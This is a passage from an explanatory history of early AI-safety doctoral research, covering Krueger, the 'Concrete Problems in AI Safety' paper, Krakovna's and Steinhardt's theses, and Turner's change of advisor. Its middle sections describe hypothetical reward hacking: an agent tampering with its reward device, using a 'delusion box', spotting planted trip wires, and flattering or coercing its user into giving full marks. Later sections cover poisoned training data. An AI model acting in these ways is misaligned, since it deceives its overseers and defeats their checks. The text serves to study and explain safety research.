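The thesis has no acknowledgements, so it has no equivalent of Leike's description of Hutter's help. Bengio told Obsolete that he had supervised Krueger's master's degree and that Krueger then continued with Courville. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* also lists Roland Memisevic among the people Krueger worked with as a graduate student. Courville's opinion of the danger is harder to establish.

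Krueger seems to have had considerable freedom. By his account, he conceived the original workshop version of the memorisation paper, helped manage the project, ran some of the experiments and did more of the writing than anyone else. He had Courville and Bengio, who were co-authors, for technical criticism. He worked on safety with people outside the university, such as Leike and Critch, and organised his own meetings at MILA. Critch had recommended a similar arrangement in *Deliberate Grad School*, with a flexible advisor and expertise from elsewhere. In Krueger's case, the advisor's laboratory was also one of the best places in the world to learn the techniques.

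Bengio sat on the jury that examined the thesis. By 2021 he had read Russell's book, but he still thought the danger was far in the future. Krueger submitted a long argument that AI might cause extinction despite Bengio's disagreement.

### Was the subject taboo?

Krueger later gave a harsher account of those years in testimony to the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons. He said that for most of his time in the field, extinction from AI had been "a taboo topic" and that researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it". He thought this had delayed public discussion by years.

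His own career does not fit easily with this. Montreal admitted him, supervised him and gave him a doctorate, and nobody seems to have punished him for arguing with Bengio in front of the whole laboratory. He told the same committee that he had been raising the subject at every opportunity for over a decade. Even in his 2015 email, he wrote that the study of these risks was quickly becoming a reputable scientific field.

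Admission is weak evidence, though. Krueger kept his views to himself when he arrived, so the university probably did not know about them when it admitted him. He also recalls that almost everyone he spoke to in the early years mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering. A student who was less sure of the argument, or who cared more about what labmates thought, might have said nothing. 80,000 Hours had warned of some professional risk in 2015, but careers that people gave up and opinions they never voiced leave no record.

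The claim fits 2013 to 2015 much better than the years that followed. Krueger described tremendous progress in a comment from about 2016. He remembers open mockery mostly giving way to polite indifference around then, as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made the subject more respectable. When strangers at conferences asked what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, and they would go on to talk about computer vision. That response is discouraging, but it is not how people usually treat a taboo subject.

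Krueger may have meant something narrower than AI safety. A researcher could study robustness or reward learning without mentioning extinction, and Krueger's four main papers could all be read as that kind of work. Doing research that might reduce the risk was probably safer than saying publicly that the risk was the reason for it. He was also asking the committee for urgent action to slow or pause AI development, and a history of silenced experts helped his case.

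Krueger's openness did not keep him out of academia. He became an assistant professor at Cambridge, where he supervised seven doctoral students and encouraged them to direct their own research, and later returned to Montreal as a professor. But universities hired him after the field had begun to change, and a student with the same opinions who finished in 2015 might not have done as well.

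## The paper that restated alignment questions as machine learning problems

Other researchers could judge Krueger's work from his papers without sharing his worries. In June 2016, six researchers tried something similar for alignment as a whole in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper restated five ways an AI system might cause unintended harm as problems that a machine learning group could start work on. It is the clearest published example of reframing, which means stating an alignment question as a problem in an accepted area of machine learning.

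"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, none of whom was a professor. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and John Schulman worked at OpenAI. Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley were doctoral students. A 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute helped fund Christiano's work on the paper, but his doctorate, which he finished in 2017, was in learning theory, according to Filan (2021). The acknowledgements thank Krueger for detailed feedback and his advisor, Aaron Courville, for helpful discussions, one of the few signs of Courville's interest in the subject.

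The paper is about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour by poorly designed machine learning systems. The term covers harm from both a superintelligence with the wrong goal and a medical program that confidently gives a wrong diagnosis. Amodei and colleagues thought researchers could discuss accidents without the extreme cases, which tended to produce "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post announcing the paper on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) made the same complaint about most earlier discussion of the subject.

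### The five problems

Amodei and colleagues illustrated all five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. They did not discuss doctoral advisors, so the last column of this table is an inference from the research they cited.

| Problem | Alignment worry | Machine learning problem | Possible advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | A system damages things its goal does not mention, as when the robot knocks over a vase | Learn a task while changing little else, including in new surroundings | Reinforcement learning or transfer learning |
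| Reward hacking | A system earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose, as when the robot shuts its eyes to avoid seeing dirt | Design rewards that still work when an agent searches for flaws in them | Reinforcement learning, adversarial learning or computer security |
| Scalable oversight | People cannot check everything a system does | Learn from rewards that the agent rarely sees | Semi-supervised learning or reinforcement learning |
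| Safe exploration | A system does irreversible harm while learning, as when the robot puts a wet mop in a socket | Learn about an environment while avoiding catastrophic actions | Robotics or control theory |
| Distributional shift | A system is confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions, as when the robot uses factory chemicals in an office | Detect unfamiliar data and give an honest estimate of uncertainty | Statistics, speech recognition or computer vision |

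Some of these problems needed much less restating in machine learning terms than others. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had large technical literatures, and roboticists could learn from helicopter crashes, without reading Bostrom, that exploration could be dangerous. Side effects and reward hacking had received less attention from machine learning researchers. Most existing work on reward hacking was theoretical, including Everitt and Hutter's paper on wireheading.

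Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for general causes of reward hacking that a student could study. One is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once it becomes a target. A robot that uses more bleach has usually cleaned more, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Another cause is that some physical device has to calculate the reward, and a capable agent might tamper with that device.

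Whether a superintelligence would do this is hard to settle by argument, so the paper proposed experiments with a "delusion box", a feature of a simulated world that lets an agent distort its own perceptions and so appear to receive a high reward. A student could look for a learning method that does the task without using the box. Designers could also plant weaknesses as trip wires and stop any agent that exploited one, although Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap.

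The experiment for distributional shift was closer to everyday engineering. A student would train a speech recogniser on standard recordings, then test it on noisy or accented speech. The program could make mistakes, but it would have to indicate when it was unsure. In an August 2016 interview (Conn's *Transcript*, 2016), Amodei said that failures of this kind in speech systems had helped interest him in safety.

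### Turning oversight into an experiment

Scalable oversight addresses the worry that people will have to rely on AI systems without being able to check everything they do. For an office-cleaning robot, the ideal test is how happy the user would be after examining the result for a few hours, but nobody has time to do this after every cleaning. A quicker test, such as whether any dirt is visible, rewards the robot for sweeping dirt under the rug.

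In four steps, Amodei and colleagues restated this problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The name comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a program has the right answers for only some of its training examples.

1. Divide the robot's work into episodes, each a complete cleaning of the office. Every episode has a true reward, which is the score the user would give after a thorough inspection.
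2. Hide most of the rewards. Out of 1,000 episodes, the robot might see the reward for 100. In the other 900 it still sees everything else, including cheap clues such as visible dirt.
3. Judge the robot on the true rewards from all 1,000 episodes, so that its work still counts when nobody inspects it.
4. Compare it with a baseline, an ordinary learning program that uses the 100 rewarded episodes and ignores the rest.

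Although nobody could inspect 1,000 real cleanings, researchers can carry out the third step in a simulation or a video game, where the computer calculates every reward and withholds most of them from the agent. The paper first suggested cart-pole, a simple standard task in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The experiment would test whether an agent that saw its reward in a random 10 percent of episodes could learn nearly as quickly as one that saw every reward.

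Suppose an ordinary agent needs to see 50 rewards before it can balance the pole, and earns one point for each episode after that. If it sees a reward only in every tenth episode, it needs 500 episodes to learn.

| Agent | Rewards shown | Episodes needed to learn | Score over 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with every reward | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Ordinary, ignoring unrewarded episodes | 100 | 500 | 500 |
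| Semi-supervised | 100 | 80 | 920 |

The semi-supervised agent in this example learns after only eight rewards and recovers 420 of the 450 points the baseline loses, a result that a student could publish.

One way is to predict the missing rewards. Suppose the floor looked clean in 60 of the 100 inspected offices, and the user was satisfied with 50 of those but found dirt under the rug in the other 10. The robot can learn that a clean-looking floor is a good sign unless it has moved the rug. It can then estimate the rewards for the 900 uninspected cleanings and learn from those too.

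In another version, the agent chooses which rewards to see. An agent learning a space game might check how many points it earned when an enemy ship blew up, and infer much of the scoring from a few such checks. Krueger's active reinforcement learning, which penalizes the agent each time it observes the reward, is closely related.

### What the experiment leaves out

The experiment keeps much of the original worry, since careful feedback is scarce, the agent's unobserved behaviour matters, and easily obtained signals can mislead it. Researchers can also make the test harder, for example by letting the agent change the score displayed on the screen without changing the real one. Amodei and colleagues even thought the method might encourage agents to be open with people, because an agent needs good evidence about its true reward, and hiding a mess makes the user's reaction worse evidence.

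However, the experiment assumes that the rewards the agent does see are correct. Suppose the robot always leaves mould behind a cupboard and the user never looks there, even during a thorough inspection. The user gives full marks to all 100 inspected cleanings and would have given full marks to the other 900, so the robot gets a perfect score while the mould keeps growing. Neither more inspections nor a better learning method would help, because the mistake is in the reward used to score the robot. Similarly, a more advanced system might write a program with a flaw that no reviewer could find.

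Manipulation goes undetected for the same reason. A robot that flatters or frightens the user into giving it full marks is scored as a success. This problem doesn't arise in cart-pole, where a simulator computes the reward and there is no user to manipulate.

In their discussion of reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent whose reward depends on a person has an incentive to "coerce or harm them", and they expected this to be particularly hard to prevent. But because they put this problem under a separate heading, a student could write a whole thesis on semi-supervised reinforcement learning without dealing with it. The Canberra work on corrupted rewards addressed this problem more directly.

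A month later, MIRI announced its own machine learning agenda, which kept more of the original question. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) includes informed oversight, the problem of training a system to act in ways that help a person judge its work. MIRI described this as only roughly equivalent to scalable oversight. It is also harder to turn into a benchmark, because researchers would need to measure how well the person understood what the system did.

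*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) again included people in the problem. Krueger and Leike helped to write this DeepMind proposal on human feedback. It builds on "Concrete Problems" but has "alignment" in its title, so by then at least some researchers at a leading laboratory saw no need to avoid the word.

### What an advisor gained

A professor of reinforcement learning who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still supervise the cart-pole project. It had a standard task and a baseline that a new student could program in a few days. NIPS and ICML, which already accepted papers on reinforcement learning, were obvious places to publish it. Thesis committees and outside examiners could judge it by their usual standards. Amodei and colleagues expected the method to be useful "independent of its relevance to safety", so an advisor risked little by agreeing to supervise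 it.

OpenAI wrote in *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), its announcement of the paper, that many machine learning researchers had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. The paper answered that doubt. Amodei said in Conn's interview that even Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, had praised it. He thought that people like Etzioni had mostly objected to vagueness, and that the paper had posed the problem so that a researcher could "sit down and write a paper on it". Amodei was describing the reception of his own work after only two months, and a critic's praise did not amount to an offer to supervise a student. But his explanation fits the 2016 survey, in which most researchers saw a real problem but did not think working on it was the best use of their time.

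The benchmarks took longer to develop than the idea. OpenAI had already added some of the problems to Gym, its collection of test environments, but more than a year later *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) reported that Gym's tasks on oversight and on interrupting an agent used only cart-pole, a simple balancing task. It introduced a wider set of small simulated worlds to test for side effects, reward gaming, unfamiliar conditions and safe exploration. As the researchers had expected, two standard learning programs learned to maximise the reward they could see but failed where that reward did not reflect what the designers wanted. A student who began in 2018 could try to beat these published results instead of building a test first, as a student who began in 2016 might have had to do.

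As with Kumar's project, though, an expert in the technique could judge only part of the thesis, and not whether a new method would help anyone oversee a system much more capable than a cart-pole agent.

### Did students rename their topics?

Students may have used this vocabulary to get alignment past doubtful professors, but that is mostly an inference from the incentives. No student or professor seems to have said publicly that they renamed an alignment topic between 2013 and 2018 to win an advisor or satisfy a reviewer.

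Amodei gave a different reason for staying close to existing systems. He told Conn's listeners that he found the work of Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought-provoking, but wanted problems he could test, correct and test again. He also said that an extremely powerful system with the problems in the paper could lead to some of the scenarios Bostrom described. The paper itself cites Bostrom and MIRI, which suggests that he and his co-authors were not trying to hide where the questions came from.

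MIRI changed the title of its 2014 agenda from "Aligning superintelligence with human interests" to "Agent foundations for aligning machine intelligence with human interests". MIRI explained that the new title made it easier to compare the old agenda with the new one. Dropping the word "superintelligence" may also have helped with academics, but MIRI did not give that as a reason.

The frankest account of choosing words for an academic audience is from 2021. Dan Hendrycks, who had started a doctorate at Berkeley in 2018, wrote "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" with Nicholas Carlini and two of the 2016 authors, Schulman and Steinhardt. Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter that they had avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) so as not to alienate readers, and had mostly left the risk of extinction implicit "to prevent needless dismissiveness". In a later post, he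 and a co-author added that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion. Hendrycks had begun collecting ideas for the paper about five years earlier, so this thinking may go back to 2016. However, he was explaining how to reach readers and did not mention persuading an advisor.

In *Diary of a Doomer*, his 2026 recollections, Krueger also writes that AI safety entered the mainstream in a "sanitized" version, without extinction, that "had to be presented to the rest of the field". He remembers meeting students at every AI conference who wanted to work on alignment but whose professors called it a waste of time. This seems to have been around 2020, so some advisors were still unconvinced after four years of more respectable vocabulary. He does not mention any student who changed a professor's mind by describing the topic differently.

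Another, more innocent explanation comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which pointed out that most research relevant to extinction is also relevant to smaller problems, so researchers tend to explain it through those problems because they are more concrete. Critch and Krueger considered this an advantage, since it gave people with different concerns a reason to work together. They also knew of no technical research agenda that discussed the risk of extinction at length.

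### Whether reframing helped

Hendrycks argued for the reframing mainly as a way to recruit more researchers. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that making AI safe will take thousands of them, and he wanted more than a third of the machine learning community to work on it. He thought interesting problems and professional prestige would attract researchers more effectively than "alignment philosophy arguments". He also thought research that made sense only for AGI would never grow fast enough. On this view, a professor who takes up robustness for reasons unrelated to AGI is still useful, because they will train students and help set the field's standards.

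The main objection is that some of this work would have happened anyway. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) argued that robustness had never been especially neglected, because companies cannot sell products that fail outside the laboratory. A student who chose robustness to reduce the risk of extinction might have added little. Critch scored several areas out of ten for how helpful they were in preventing extinction and how neglected they were.

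| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 9 | 8 |

Critch called the scores entirely subjective, and they are useful mainly for showing where his objection applies. His objection is strongest for distributional shift, which already had commercial backing. It is much weaker for side effects, which he thought more helpful and more neglected. A student working on penalties for side effects also had less competition from industry. Critch conceded that reinforcement learning researchers had somewhat neglected robustness, and that this had improved by 2020 partly because AI safety had grown. That is some evidence that reframing changed what researchers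 worked on.

Christiano replied to Critch in the comments that he thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities. Suppose a company releases a system when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 100. Better research on robustness might change the scores at release from 60 for reliability and 40 for speed to 70 and 30, giving the public a more reliable system. If companies instead released a product as soon as it reached a fixed level of reliability, the research would only bring the release forward, and the product would be no safer.

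Critch answered that reliability matters so much in these decisions that he could treat it as the only factor. This is probably too strong. Companies have since released chatbots that they knew would sometimes invent facts, because the products were useful enough in other ways. Critch's model may be more accurate for a driverless car or a medical device.

Christiano also questioned whether robustness was the easy part. People can test a system only under the conditions available to them, but they need to know whether it will behave the same way elsewhere. He wrote that many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that its designers would have recognised as bad if they had seen it in training. Hendrycks and his co-author accepted that many researchers were already studying how to protect systems from deliberately misleading inputs, but still rated the problem as highly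 important, partly because of how AI systems might interact. If one AI learns a model of human values and another tries to score well on it, the second will in effect search for the first one's mistakes, which a company that sells image recognition has little reason to prepare for.

Extra researchers could also do harm if their methods made people overconfident. Critch and Krueger warned that techniques that work on present systems but fail on more capable ones could create a false sense of security. The cart-pole experiment could do this if people forget that its rewards are always correct.

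The reframing only partly explains alignment's later popularity. Krueger recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that interest in this practical kind of safety research grew slowly for several years, then much faster from 2020 because companies needed alignment methods to make large language models useful. A student applying in 2017 would have done so before that faster growth began.

Critch's comparison between research areas may have mattered less to that student than to an established researcher, because the student needed an advisor to agree to the topic. If the alternative was a thesis on making image classifiers slightly more accurate, the student gave up little by working on robustness and learned skills that could be useful later. A student whom Russell or Hutter was willing to supervise gave up more by choosing a problem that companies were already paying people to solve.

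## Harvard and Stanford: theses on interpretability and robustness

Victoria Krakovna at Harvard and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford both took the long-term risks of AI seriously as doctoral students but wrote theses on conventional subjects. Krakovna finished hers, on interpretable models, in 2016, and Steinhardt finished his, on robust learning, in 2018. Krakovna credits her choice of subject to her contact with AI researchers, while Steinhardt says he arrived at robustness by asking how to make AI systems do what people want. Neither says they disguised an interest in alignment to satisfy an advisor, though it can look that way from the outside. Steinhardt's advisor, Percy Liang, shared his concern by 2017 at the latest.

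### How Krakovna came to interpretability

Victoria Krakovna said in an undated Future of Life Institute profile that she became convinced of the importance of AI safety in graduate school, after getting involved in the rationality community, a loose network of people who try to improve their reasoning. This led her to co-found the institute in 2014. Through its events she met AI researchers and followed their latest work, which drew her thesis towards machine learning, and she "ended up working on" interpretability.

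*Building Interpretable Models: From Bayesian Networks to Neural Networks* (Krakovna, 2016), a Harvard statistics thesis, names two advisors, the statistician Jun Liu and the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez. The thesis's record in Harvard's DASH repository (*Krakovna, Viktoriya*) is dated 13 September 2016 and also lists David Harrington, who was probably another member of the committee.

The thesis fits her account of moving towards machine learning. She developed a statistical method with Liu, simplified another for messy data during an internship at Google, and studied neural networks with Doshi-Velez. In the acknowledgements she thanked Harvard's machine learning lab for welcoming her to the computer science department in her last year.

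### A classifier that people can read

Krakovna's main method, the Selective Bayesian Forest Classifier, predicts a category from a list of features. It might predict whether a patient has heart disease from age, blood pressure and so on. It also produces a diagram showing which features matter and in which combinations.

A program that screens features one at a time can easily miss combinations. Suppose a disease strikes everyone who carries exactly one of two gene variants, and nobody else. If half the population carries each variant, independently of the other, then half the people with the first variant are ill, and so are half the people without it. The same is true of the second. The program would discard both variants, although together they predict the disease perfectly.

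The opposite mistake is to count related features separately. A simple classifier called naive Bayes assumes that features are unrelated once the category is known, so it would treat a temperature in Celsius and the same temperature in Fahrenheit as two signs of fever. Krakovna's method starts from naive Bayes and adds links between features:

1. Divide the features into a signal group, related to the category, and a noise group.
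2. Within each group, link related features into trees, in which each feature has at most one parent.
3. Score the arrangement by how well it fits the data, with a penalty for extra links and extra signal features.
4. Change the arrangement at random at least 10,000 times, for example by moving a branch to another tree, and favour arrangements with better scores.
5. Average the predictions of a sample of these arrangements.

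In the final diagram, a feature is darker if it was often in the signal group, and a line between two features is thicker if the program often linked them. A doctor can therefore see roughly what a prediction is based on.

### How well it worked

Krakovna compared the method with nine others on 25 small data sets and six with hundreds or thousands of features. The method predicted about as well as several of the strongest. In records of 270 heart patients, it linked chest pain with angina, and maximum heart rate with two electrocardiogram measurements. These links are medically plausible, but nobody knew the right diagram for real patients.

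Artificial data allow a stricter test because the designer knows which features are useful. One set from a 2003 competition had 20 useful features and 480 useless ones. Krakovna's method picked out exactly the right 20, while random forest, a popular method that combines many decision trees, got 19. However, random forest made better predictions.

In a simulation by Krakovna, the new method was right 93 percent of the time with 100 features and 92 percent with 10,000. The best of the other methods was right 68 percent and 58 percent of the time. The test favoured the new method because she had built the data from clusters of related features, which the method is designed to find.

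In another simulation, Krakovna assigned each category at random, as if by coin toss, so no feature could predict it. With its standard settings, the program still put linked noise features in the signal group, a more worrying fault. Doubling one penalty fixed this. An explanation based on noise may be worse than none, because it gives people confidence in a prediction they should ignore.

The thesis comes closest to later alignment research in its last chapter, on neural networks that process sequences. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez combined such a network with a hidden Markov model, a simpler model that moves between a fixed number of states. When they trained the combination on Shakespeare and on computer code, the Markov model learned to recognise features such as spaces and punctuation, which left less for the network to learn. They had hoped this would make the network's internal values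 easier to explain, but it did not, at least by their measure, which was the size of the decision tree needed to predict each value.

### One sentence about accidents

Krakovna's two-page introduction mostly defends interpretability on practical grounds. Doctors want to know why a program recommends something, programmers need to find errors, and new European rules gave people a right to ask for an explanation of automated decisions. She raises the long-term concern in one sentence, writing that as AI methods become more autonomous and powerful, "avoiding accidents and unintended consequences will be a crucial and difficult challenge", and citing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which had come out three months earlier. She adds that this makes it all the more important to understand models' weaknesses, but she does not discuss superintelligence or extinction.

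A reader could take that sentence as a remark about self-driving cars, but Krakovna did not hide her other interests. She thanked her co-founders at the Future of Life Institute for their encouragement and advice, and the institute had listed her as a contact when it announced its 2015 grants, so her advisors could easily have known what she thought about AI risk.

### Steinhardt's path to robustness

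Steinhardt was already thinking about AI risk when he chose his field. In a podcast from about 2021, Imbue's *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, he recalled giving up a plan to become a mathematician because he wanted his work to have more effect on society. By 2011 he expected AI to have a huge impact within 50 or 100 years. He had read arguments that it would be very dangerous and others that it would be one of the best technologies ever, and was not sure which to believe. It seemed important either way, so he went to graduate school in machine learning.

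He also had outside funding. The Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* lists him as a 2012 fellow, and he held a National Science Foundation fellowship.

Steinhardt's first topic was how a program should reason when it has too little computing power to consider every possibility. He later called this a poor choice, because deep learning soon made much of the problem irrelevant. He then looked for a way to specify formally what an AI system should do, but found this far too hard. So he turned to the more modest question of when people can rely on a piece of software. To rely on it, they need to know the conditions under which it works. Machine learning doesn't meet this requirement, because its guarantees usually cover only data like the training data, and nobody can tell from one example whether that condition holds.

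A second line of thought came directly from alignment. A system that learns from examples keeps receiving new observations that can correct its mistakes about the physical world. It may get much less feedback about what people want, especially if it is more intelligent than they are or acts too fast for them to respond. It could then learn their wishes in familiar situations but get them wrong in new ones.

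Steinhardt spent about two years on changes in data before turning to deliberate corruption. He had been looking for ways to collect large amounts of information about people's preferences from online workers. Some workers would give bad answers, so he wanted something like an error-correcting code for human feedback. He and his collaborators then realised that the mathematics applied to any corrupted training data, which became the subject of his thesis.

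### Ten bad readings

The problem is easy when each data point is a single number. Suppose 100 sensors measure a quantity whose true value is 0. Ninety give readings near 0, and an attacker sets the other ten to 50. The average is then about (90 × 0 + 10 × 50) / 100 = 5, but the median, the middle value when the readings are in order, stays near 0. If the attacker changes the ten readings to 5,000, the average rises to about 500 and the median does not change.

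*Introduction to robust statistics* dates the study of such problems to the 1960s, so Steinhardt's subject was respectable long before anyone connected it with AI safety. But the old solutions do not carry over to modern machine learning, which uses data with thousands or millions of dimensions.

Suppose each reading consists of 10,000 numbers instead of one. In genuine readings, the numbers vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so most fall between −2 and 2. These small deviations add up, and a typical reading lies √10,000 = 100 units from the true centre. The attacker supplies 10 percent of a very large set of readings, and every number in the planted readings is 1. The planted readings are also 100 units from the centre, and no single number in them looks odd, so a rule that discards distant readings would keep them.

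| Estimate of the centre | Error in each number | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.10 | 10 |
| Median of each number separately | 0.14 | 14 |

The median does worse than the average here. Its error in each number is small, but 10,000 small errors in the same direction add up to a large one.

Anyone who knew the attacker's pattern could find the planted readings by adding up the numbers in each reading. A planted reading would total 10,000, and a genuine one would usually total within a few hundred of 0. But the attacker could make any of the numbers −1 instead of 1, which gives 2 to the power of 10,000 possible patterns, far too many to check. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) pointed out in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that until recently no efficient method was known even for estimating an average under natural assumptions.

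Several research groups solved versions of the problem around 2016. Many of their methods look for the direction in which the data vary most. A large group of planted points far from the centre increases the variation in its direction, and a computer can find that direction without trying every pattern.

### What the thesis proved

The early solutions were complicated, and each relied on particular assumptions about the genuine data. In *Resilience*, Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) looked for a simple condition that would cover many cases. That condition became the central idea of the thesis.

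A set of data is resilient if deleting any small part of it hardly changes its average. The incomes of 90 teachers are probably resilient, but those of 89 teachers and a billionaire are not, because leaving out the billionaire changes the average enormously. If the genuine data can include a billionaire, nobody can tell whether an attacker has added one.

A set is (σ, ε)-resilient around a point μ if every subset containing at least a fraction 1 − ε of its points has an average within σ of μ. If 90 of 100 readings are genuine and form a resilient set, the method finds any 90 readings that are resilient and uses their centre μ as the estimate.

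Even if the chosen set includes all ten planted readings, its other 80 are genuine. These 80 are a large part of both sets, so their average is within σ of the true centre because the genuine set is resilient, and within σ of the estimate because the chosen set is too. The estimate can therefore be wrong by at most 2σ, whatever the attacker did. Here ε has to be one ninth, since the shared readings leave out ten of the 90 in each set.

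This proves that the data contain enough information for a good estimate, but the search is impractical because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 90 readings from 100, and real data sets are much larger. In *Robust learning*, Steinhardt (2018) therefore developed two families of efficient algorithms for data whose spread is limited in certain ways. He applied them to estimating averages, clustering, and stochastic optimisation, which is used to train most machine learning models.

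Steinhardt also studied how to learn from data that are mostly bad. If only a third of the data are genuine, an attacker can make two other sets that look just as plausible, so no method can identify the real one. A method can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is probably close to the truth. Someone with a few readings from a trusted source could then choose among them. Steinhardt told Imbue that this result had surprised people more than anything else in his research, though its practical significance was not entirely clear.

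For alignment, the readings might be people's ratings of an AI system's behaviour, with careless or malicious raters in place of the attacker. The theorems would bound the damage those raters could do, but not the damage from mistakes that all the raters share.

### A thesis without the argument for it

The abstract of Steinhardt's thesis treats robust learning as a question in statistics and algorithms and does not mention AI risk. The introduction to "Resilience" takes the same approach and describes the attack as a game between Alice and Bob. The only hint of another interest is a footnote acknowledging a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

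Steinhardt discussed the subject openly elsewhere. On his Stanford page, *Jacob Steinhardt (jsteinhardt@cs)*, he wrote that he was interested in the long-term impacts of AI and linked to some preliminary thoughts. The page also lists a June 2015 essay, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. A year later he co-wrote "Concrete Problems".

By August 2015 Steinhardt was also a science advisor to Open Philanthropy. In Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, August 19, 2015* (2015), he discussed security research that might matter little then but would take decades and be important once AI was far more capable. Computer scientists could prove simple facts about a program, such as that a number stays within a range, but lacked the mathematics to state what a complicated system should do in the real world. He thought too few people were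 studying this. He also warned that AI might let a small group of hackers control a fleet of self-driving cars and give each car different instructions.

Anyone who looked up Steinhardt's work could therefore have learned that he worried about advanced AI. He left this concern out of his thesis, but he did not hide it from Liang.

### Liang's safety grants

Liang's 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute funded a project called "Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness". *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016) reprints his proposal, which began with three weaknesses in machine learning. A system can match its training examples without learning the human values behind them. It may behave unpredictably in new conditions, as a driverless car might in a natural disaster. It also usually cannot detect that its assumptions no longer hold.

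Liang proposed a remedy for each. The first was to train systems for the worst case within a range of possible conditions instead of for one expected set. The second was to infer the process that had produced the examples. The third was to test the system's assumptions while it ran and switch to a safe fallback if they failed.

An early result was a program that turns English questions into database queries and, under the researchers' assumptions, is guaranteed either to answer correctly or to decline to answer. Liang told Marquart (2018), in *Transparent and Interpretable AI*, that a system asked how many painkillers to take should decline to answer rather than guess. The project's other listed publication, by Steinhardt and Liang, was about estimating a model's error without knowing the right answers.

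The grant shows that Liang was willing to supervise work close to Steinhardt's interests, but his reasons are less clear. Most of the institute's projects were due to begin by September 2015. Steinhardt had probably turned to robustness about a year earlier, so he may have influenced the proposal as much as Liang influenced his thesis.

Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University* (2017) is better evidence of Liang's own views. In May 2017 it announced $1,337,600 over four years for Liang and about three graduate students to work on safety and alignment. The foundation was "highly confident" that he understood and shared its interests and values in this area. It disagreed with him about which problems were most promising, though he had already changed its programme officer's mind about one of them. Liang thought that experiments on current systems could yield principles that would help prevent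 a global catastrophe, and might also attract more researchers to the problem.

Open Philanthropy was justifying a large grant, so it had a reason to describe Liang favourably. But it also knew his group well, because Steinhardt was advising Open Philanthropy, and it later gave the group another $1.5 million. Liang planned to spend only about 20 percent of his research time on this work. None of this shows what he believed in 2012, when Steinhardt arrived.

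### Did they choose their topics to suit an advisor?

Neither student's account of choosing a topic mentions an advisor's preferences. Those preferences may still have influenced them, since people rarely volunteer that they picked a subject to please someone, and both were looking back after the choice had turned out well. But Steinhardt's explanation is detailed and includes several false starts, which makes it more convincing than a claim that he had always cared about robustness. He also had his own funding and an advisor who came to share his concern, so he had less need than most students to disguise his interests.

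Steinhardt learned to present his work differently to reviewers after conferences rejected several of his early papers. He blamed the rejections on not knowing how to explain unusual ideas. He was talking mainly about his first topic, reasoning with limited computing power, and he described the lesson as one about writing rather than about which subjects to avoid.

Krakovna's case is less clear because she explained it only briefly. Her first method extends one that Liu had helped develop for finding combinations of genes linked to disease, and Doshi-Velez had published on interpretability in 2015, so each part of the thesis suited one of her advisors. She may have adapted to them, but students usually build on their advisors' work, and many choose an advisor because they already like the subject. Interpretability was also a reasonable choice for someone worried about powerful AI, and Critch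 later rated it highly.

### After the doctorate

Krakovna joined DeepMind's safety team after finishing her thesis, and by 2017 had worked with Everitt on a paper about corrupted rewards. The paper used little from her thesis, so she probably benefited more from her general training in machine learning than from her results on interpretability. Her role at the Future of Life Institute must have helped too. She told the institute that she was working on problems with general AI before it existed, and that her research "could be very important or it could be absolutely useless".

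Steinhardt spent four months at Open Philanthropy and six at OpenAI before joining Berkeley's statistics faculty in 2019, where he could supervise alignment students. He said the research from his last two years at Stanford was most of what got him an academic job. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, lists robustness and alignment as separate problems rather than treating robustness as a substitute for alignment.

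## Oregon State: changing advisors to work on alignment

In early 2018, Alex Turner was a second-year doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, working on computational chemistry. His advisor disagreed with him about the importance of preparing safety measures for more advanced AI. Krakovna and Steinhardt could follow their interests without leaving an advisor, but Turner did not expect that he could. By June he had a new advisor, Prasad Tadepalli, and a summer internship at CHAI, Berkeley's alignment centre.

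Turner described the change that month in *Swimming Upstream* (Turner, 2018), a post on the forum LessWrong. He did not yet know how the internship or the doctorate would turn out, so hindsight probably affected his account less than it affected Krueger's recollections. But he was writing for readers who admired careful planning and offered his story as an example of it.

### What Turner stood to lose

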